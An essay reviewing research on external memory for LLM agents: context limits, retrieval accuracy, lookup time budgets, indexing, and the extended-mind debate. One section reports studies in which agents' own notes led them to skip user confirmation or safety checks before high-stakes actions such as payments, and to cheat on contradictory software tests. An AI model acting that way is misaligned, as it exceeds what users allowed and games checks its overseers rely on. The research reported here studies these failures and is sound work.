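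One reason for an agent to keep notes outside its context window is that the window has limited space. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a context window of a million tokens for a model released in September 2026. That is enough for several long novels, but an agent that spends days reading source code and the output of other programs can fill it.

In *Memory in the Loop*, Yusuf Khan and Carlo Lipizzi reproduced the problem on a small scale. A user planning a trip mentions five requirements, such as being vegetarian, in the first three turns and later asks the agent to list them. By then the agent can see only the last four messages. Khan and Lipizzi tested four GPT-5 models, five times each.

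| What the agent had | Requirements recalled, out of 5 (range of the four models' averages) |
|---|---|
| No help | 0 |
| A warning that earlier messages would disappear | 0 |
| An instruction to restate every requirement in every reply | 5.0 |
| A store it could write to and search | 3.6–4.8 |
| The same store, with a check that rejected near-duplicates | 4.8–5.0 |

Restating the requirements worked perfectly, but the agent had to repeat the same sentences in every reply. In a version with 25 turns, this made the conversation 23% to 58% more expensive, depending on the model. The store with the duplicate check added at most 26% to the cost, and for every model it was cheaper than restating.

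Text that stays in the window also costs money, because the model takes it as input at every step. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means keeping the results of processing text that has not changed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. An agent that takes 200 steps with 500,000 tokens in its window reads 100 million tokens, which would cost $800 at the full price and $20 from the cache. Caching therefore weakens the financial reason for moving text out of the window. It doesn't reduce the cost of repeatedly restating notes, because each restatement is new output, which costs $40 per million tokens.

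A model may also miss facts in a long text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy on the longer texts. The best models have largely overcome this problem on simple tests. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two facts among unrelated sentences and asked questions that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly, even with a million characters of text. On a harder test, models had to cite two pieces of evidence hidden in a book. GPT-5 cited them 95% and 99% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited them 65% and 21% of the time.

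An agent that searches a store can miss facts too. Banerjee and colleagues tested a standard search on questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. The search returned the ten passages most similar to each question. These passages contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from these passages, compared with 86% when it received a long text containing the right articles and 20 others. This comparison favours the long text, because the researchers made sure that it contained the right articles. An agent can also search again for facts that the first search missed.

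### How many lookups an agent can afford

Khan and Lipizzi interpret two of Otto's criteria, that his notebook is always there and easy to use, as a limit on access time. Suppose a designer lets memory take up at most a share $\beta$ of an agent's time. If a step of reasoning takes $r$ seconds and a lookup takes $c$, then $f$ lookups per step take $fc$ seconds out of a total of $r+fc$. Setting $fc=\beta(r+fc)$ gives the largest number the agent can afford:

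$$f_{\max}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

Suppose the limit is 10% and a reasoning step takes one second. If the store is inside the agent's own process, a lookup takes 0.117 milliseconds, including the time to convert the query into numbers the store can search with, so the agent can make about 950 lookups per step. If both the store and the conversion are on a network, a lookup takes 312 milliseconds, so the agent can make only 0.36 per step, or roughly one every three steps.

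Otto needs several seconds to find a page, which is too slow for even one lookup per step of thought. Khan and Lipizzi accept this and classify his notebook as long-term memory, not working memory. They also concede that measuring speed can't answer the objection that a resource may affect thinking without being part of it. They claim only that a fast enough store plays the role that AI researchers already call working memory. The formula is therefore more useful for designing an agent than for deciding what is part of its mind.

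Khan and Lipizzi also tested whether slow lookups lead to worse results. An agent received 24 security alerts, six at a time, and had to decide which to investigate. Half were reworded duplicates of earlier alerts, and the agent could see only its last four exchanges. Before each investigation, a program checked a store to see whether the agent had already done it. If the checks for a group of six took more than 100 milliseconds in total, the agent continued without them. They then slowed the store down.

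| Delay added to each lookup | Lookups that fitted in the time limit | Repeated investigations, out of 12 duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 |
| 5 milliseconds | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 milliseconds | 17 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 milliseconds | 8–9 | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 milliseconds | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 milliseconds | 0 | 7.2 |

The store gave correct answers at every speed. When it was slow, the agent repeated work because it had no time for the checks, and without them the models recognised only about five of the 12 duplicates.

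This shows that access time can affect what an agent does, but the size of the effect depends on the time limit. At 110 milliseconds each, 19 lookups would take about two seconds and prevent about seven repeated investigations. The lookups would be worthwhile if each repeat wasted more than 0.3 seconds, and investigating a security alert surely takes longer. A designer following the resource-rational account would therefore raise the time limit rather than give up the lookups.

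In a simpler solution, the software loaded the store's contents into the window once at the start of each group, and the agent repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations on average. This method can't catch duplicates within the same group, so checking every time matters more when an agent takes many steps between loads.

### A fast store that the agent hardly read

In the trip-planning experiment, each search of the store took about a tenth of a millisecond, so the agents could have searched it constantly. They saved up to 17 items but searched only once per conversation, when the user asked for the list. The search returned at most eight items, several of which were often copies of the same requirement. Every requirement the agents missed was in the store but not among those eight items. The check for near-duplicates helped because it left more room in the results for different requirements.

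Khan and Lipizzi count a fast store as working memory only if the agent's program is set up to consult it. The store of past investigations qualifies, because a program searched it before every investigation that the time limit allowed, but the store of trip requirements does not. However, the instructions told the agents to search when the user asked about earlier information, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have searched without that instruction.

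### Why an index helps

The agents looking for trip requirements had at most 17 items to search. With thousands of pages, the way an agent organises its notes matters much more. In *The Library Theorem*, Zachary Mainen calculates how many pages an agent must read to find one item if it can read only one page at a time.

Suppose the store has 1,000 pages. Without an index, the agent knows nothing about a page until it reads it. The item could therefore be on the last page it opens, and on average it will have to read about 500. Now suppose the agent has an index in which each page divides the remaining material into ten parts and identifies the right one. The first index page narrows the search to 100 pages, the next to ten, and the third to one. The agent then reads that page, for a total of four. In general, with $N$ pages and an index that divides the material into $b$ parts each time,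 the agent needs at most

$$\lceil\log_b N\rceil+1$$

page reads, rounding up.

The difference grows when an agent keeps adding to its notes. If it adds one page and looks up one item at each of 1,000 steps, it will read about 250,000 pages without an index and fewer than 4,000 with one.

Computer scientists published this kind of index for large files in 1972. Mainen's contribution is to apply the same mathematics to language models, whose context window works like a page of limited size. The theorem assumes that an accurate index already exists, and it doesn't show that a language model can build a good one.

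Mainen also tested GPT-4o-mini on finding the four-letter string paired with a given number. Each page had ten entries. The table gives the median number of pages the model read, followed by the percentage of correct answers.

| Entries | No index | Sorted pages, no index | Index | Index with wrong page numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3; 100% | 4; 100% | 1; 100% | 3; 94% |
| 100 | 6; 100% | 5; 100% | 1; 100% | 6; 88% |
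| 200 | 9; 98% | 7; 100% | 1; 94% | 11; 74% |
| 500 | 21; 94% | 21; 97% | 1; 94% | 15.5; 58% |

The correct index didn't make the answers more accurate, but it reduced how much the model had to read. With 2,000 entries, a search took about 914,000 tokens without the index and 6,000 with it, excluding the tokens used to read the index itself.

When the pages were in order, a model could find an entry by opening the middle page, ruling out half the store, and repeating this with the remaining pages. This takes about six reads for 500 entries. GPT-4o-mini lost track of which pages it had ruled out, but the newer GPT-5.4 used the method well and needed five reads.

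### When the model answers from memory

Random strings appear nowhere in a model's training data, so the model has to look them up. Mainen also used encyclopedia entries, on topics that GPT-4o-mini's training data already covered. The index for these had two levels, a list of sections and a list of pages within each section. The model answered 90% of questions correctly with up to 100 entries, but only 27% with 200 and 43% with 500. With 200 entries, 22 of the 30 attempts used up their 100,000-token limit, and most never opened a page of entries. The model kept generating plausible answers from its parameters instead of following the index.

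Mainen attributes this failure to the familiar content, because the same index worked well for numbers and random strings. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because with an ordinary one-level index for the encyclopedia, the model got 100% right with 200 entries and 90% with 500. Familiar content seems to cause trouble mainly when the lookup takes several steps, giving the model more opportunities to abandon the process. Mainen reports no encyclopedia results for GPT-5.4, so newer models may not have this problem.

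Models can also neglect text that is already in their window. When Banerjee and colleagues planted statements in the text that contradicted general knowledge, most models gave fewer answers that were both correct and supported by the text. The drop varied a lot between models. For GLM-5.2, an open model, the share of such answers fell only from 73% to 70%.

Mainen recommends that language models build indexes, which requires understanding the material, and that ordinary programs follow them. A program won't skip the lookup out of overconfidence, as a language model might, but it will also follow an index that is wrong.

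### Trust and the cost of checking

The last column of the table shows what happened when Mainen shuffled the index's page numbers, so that the index usually gave the wrong page. With 500 entries, accuracy fell to 58%, compared with 94% without an index. Reading one wrong page shouldn't cause such a large drop, since the model could still have searched the rest. It read fewer pages than it did without an index, so it may have given up too early.

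Otto trusts his notebook in much the same way. This makes sense if his entries are nearly always right and checking them would mean phoning the museum before every visit. Suppose acting on a wrong entry loses 5 units of value, while a check uses effort worth 0.05 and always finds the mistake. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 1% of the entries are wrong. Twin Otto, whose notebook has the wrong street, may have been reasonable not to check.

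However, a note that is reliable in one situation may be dangerous in another. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues, including Thomas Griffiths (2026), studied notes that agents write about their users. While an agent was doing a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told it not to keep asking for confirmation, and the agent saved a note. In a later session, software automatically loaded the note and gave the agent a task with much higher stakes, such as making a large payment, where it should have asked the user or run a safety check.

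When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no memory of the chore, they acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. When they had their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. When they had a full transcript of the earlier conversation, the rates for the two models ranged from 10% to 60%.

The notes were usually worse than the transcripts because they left out the circumstances. One note read that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 notes that the researchers rated, 93% gave broader permission than the user had. In terms of rate-distortion theory, the agents saved space by discarding a detail that made no difference to the chore but was essential for the payment. Keeping the whole transcript would not fully solve this, since agents also drew overly broad conclusions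 from transcripts. On tasks that required the agent to carry out a batch of decisions, transcripts were often about as harmful as notes.

Stronger models do not always handle their notes better. In another experiment, agents correctly updated ten outdated software tests and wrote notes about how they had done it. They then faced tests that contradicted the specification, which they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%, but raised the older Sonnet 4.6's by only four percentage points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%. But after reading notes about users who wanted stricter criticism, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Without notes, no model did so more than 4% of the time.

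The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to expose this kind of failure, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. But they show that an agent can trust its own notes too much. These notes were available, easy to access and trusted, which is what Clark requires for a notebook to be part of someone's mind. An agent that checked whether each note applied to its current task would be safer, but it would meet the trust condition less fully.

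Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, draw a similar conclusion about people who use language models. People should check a model's answers because models are often overconfident, whereas Otto uses his notebook without checking it. A model that someone uses well is therefore "consulted, not extended", meaning that it is a source of advice rather than part of the user's mind. Margondai and colleagues prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", which can apply to systems that people don't trust automatically.

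The conclusion follows if automatic trust is necessary, but that condition is hard to apply strictly. People sometimes doubt their own memories too, as when they go back to see whether they locked the door. Clark and Chalmers also proposed the condition for beliefs, not for steps in a calculation. A pupil who checks the 2,082 before adding it to 27,760 still uses it to get the answer. Checking a note may therefore show that the agent doesn't yet believe it, but a note that passes the check can still be part of the agent's reasoning.

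### What the idea of externalisation explains

The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* argues that developers first tried to improve agents by changing the model's parameters, then by changing its prompts, and now increasingly by building better software around it. This software stores three kinds of information outside the model: memories of what has happened, written procedures for doing tasks, and rules for communicating with other programs.

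The review's idea that a store replaces recall with recognition comes from the psychologist Donald Norman's work on aids such as lists. The review argues that, similarly, saved procedures let an agent follow instructions instead of working out how to do a job.

The review gives many examples of developers moving work out of models, and notes that separately developed agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have arrived at similar designs. This is good evidence of a trend, but weaker evidence that the trend is why agents have improved, because the models inside them improved during the same years. The review states that many of the largest gains in reliability came without any change to the model, but it also acknowledges that most current benchmarks can't separate the surrounding software's contribution from the model's.

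The general thesis is also hard to test. The review accepts that better models can make outside software unnecessary, for example when a model becomes so good at producing correctly formatted output that no program needs to check it. It describes the boundary between model and software as moving in both directions. That is probably true, but it means the thesis doesn't predict whether a particular piece of work will move out of the model or back into it.

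The review recommends storing information outside the model if it changes often, if several agents will reuse it, or if people need to inspect it. It also warns that every additional file or tool takes time and uses space in the context window. These considerations are sensible, but the review doesn't measure them against one another, so a designer still has to estimate whether a particular store is worth using.

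The review suggests finding out what the outside software contributes by removing parts of it, or by changing the model while keeping the software the same. Mainen's lookup experiment did both on a small scale. With an index to 500 entries, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 each read one page. With sorted pages and no index, GPT-4o-mini read 21 pages and GPT-5.4 read five, so the index saved the older model 20 page reads and the newer one four.
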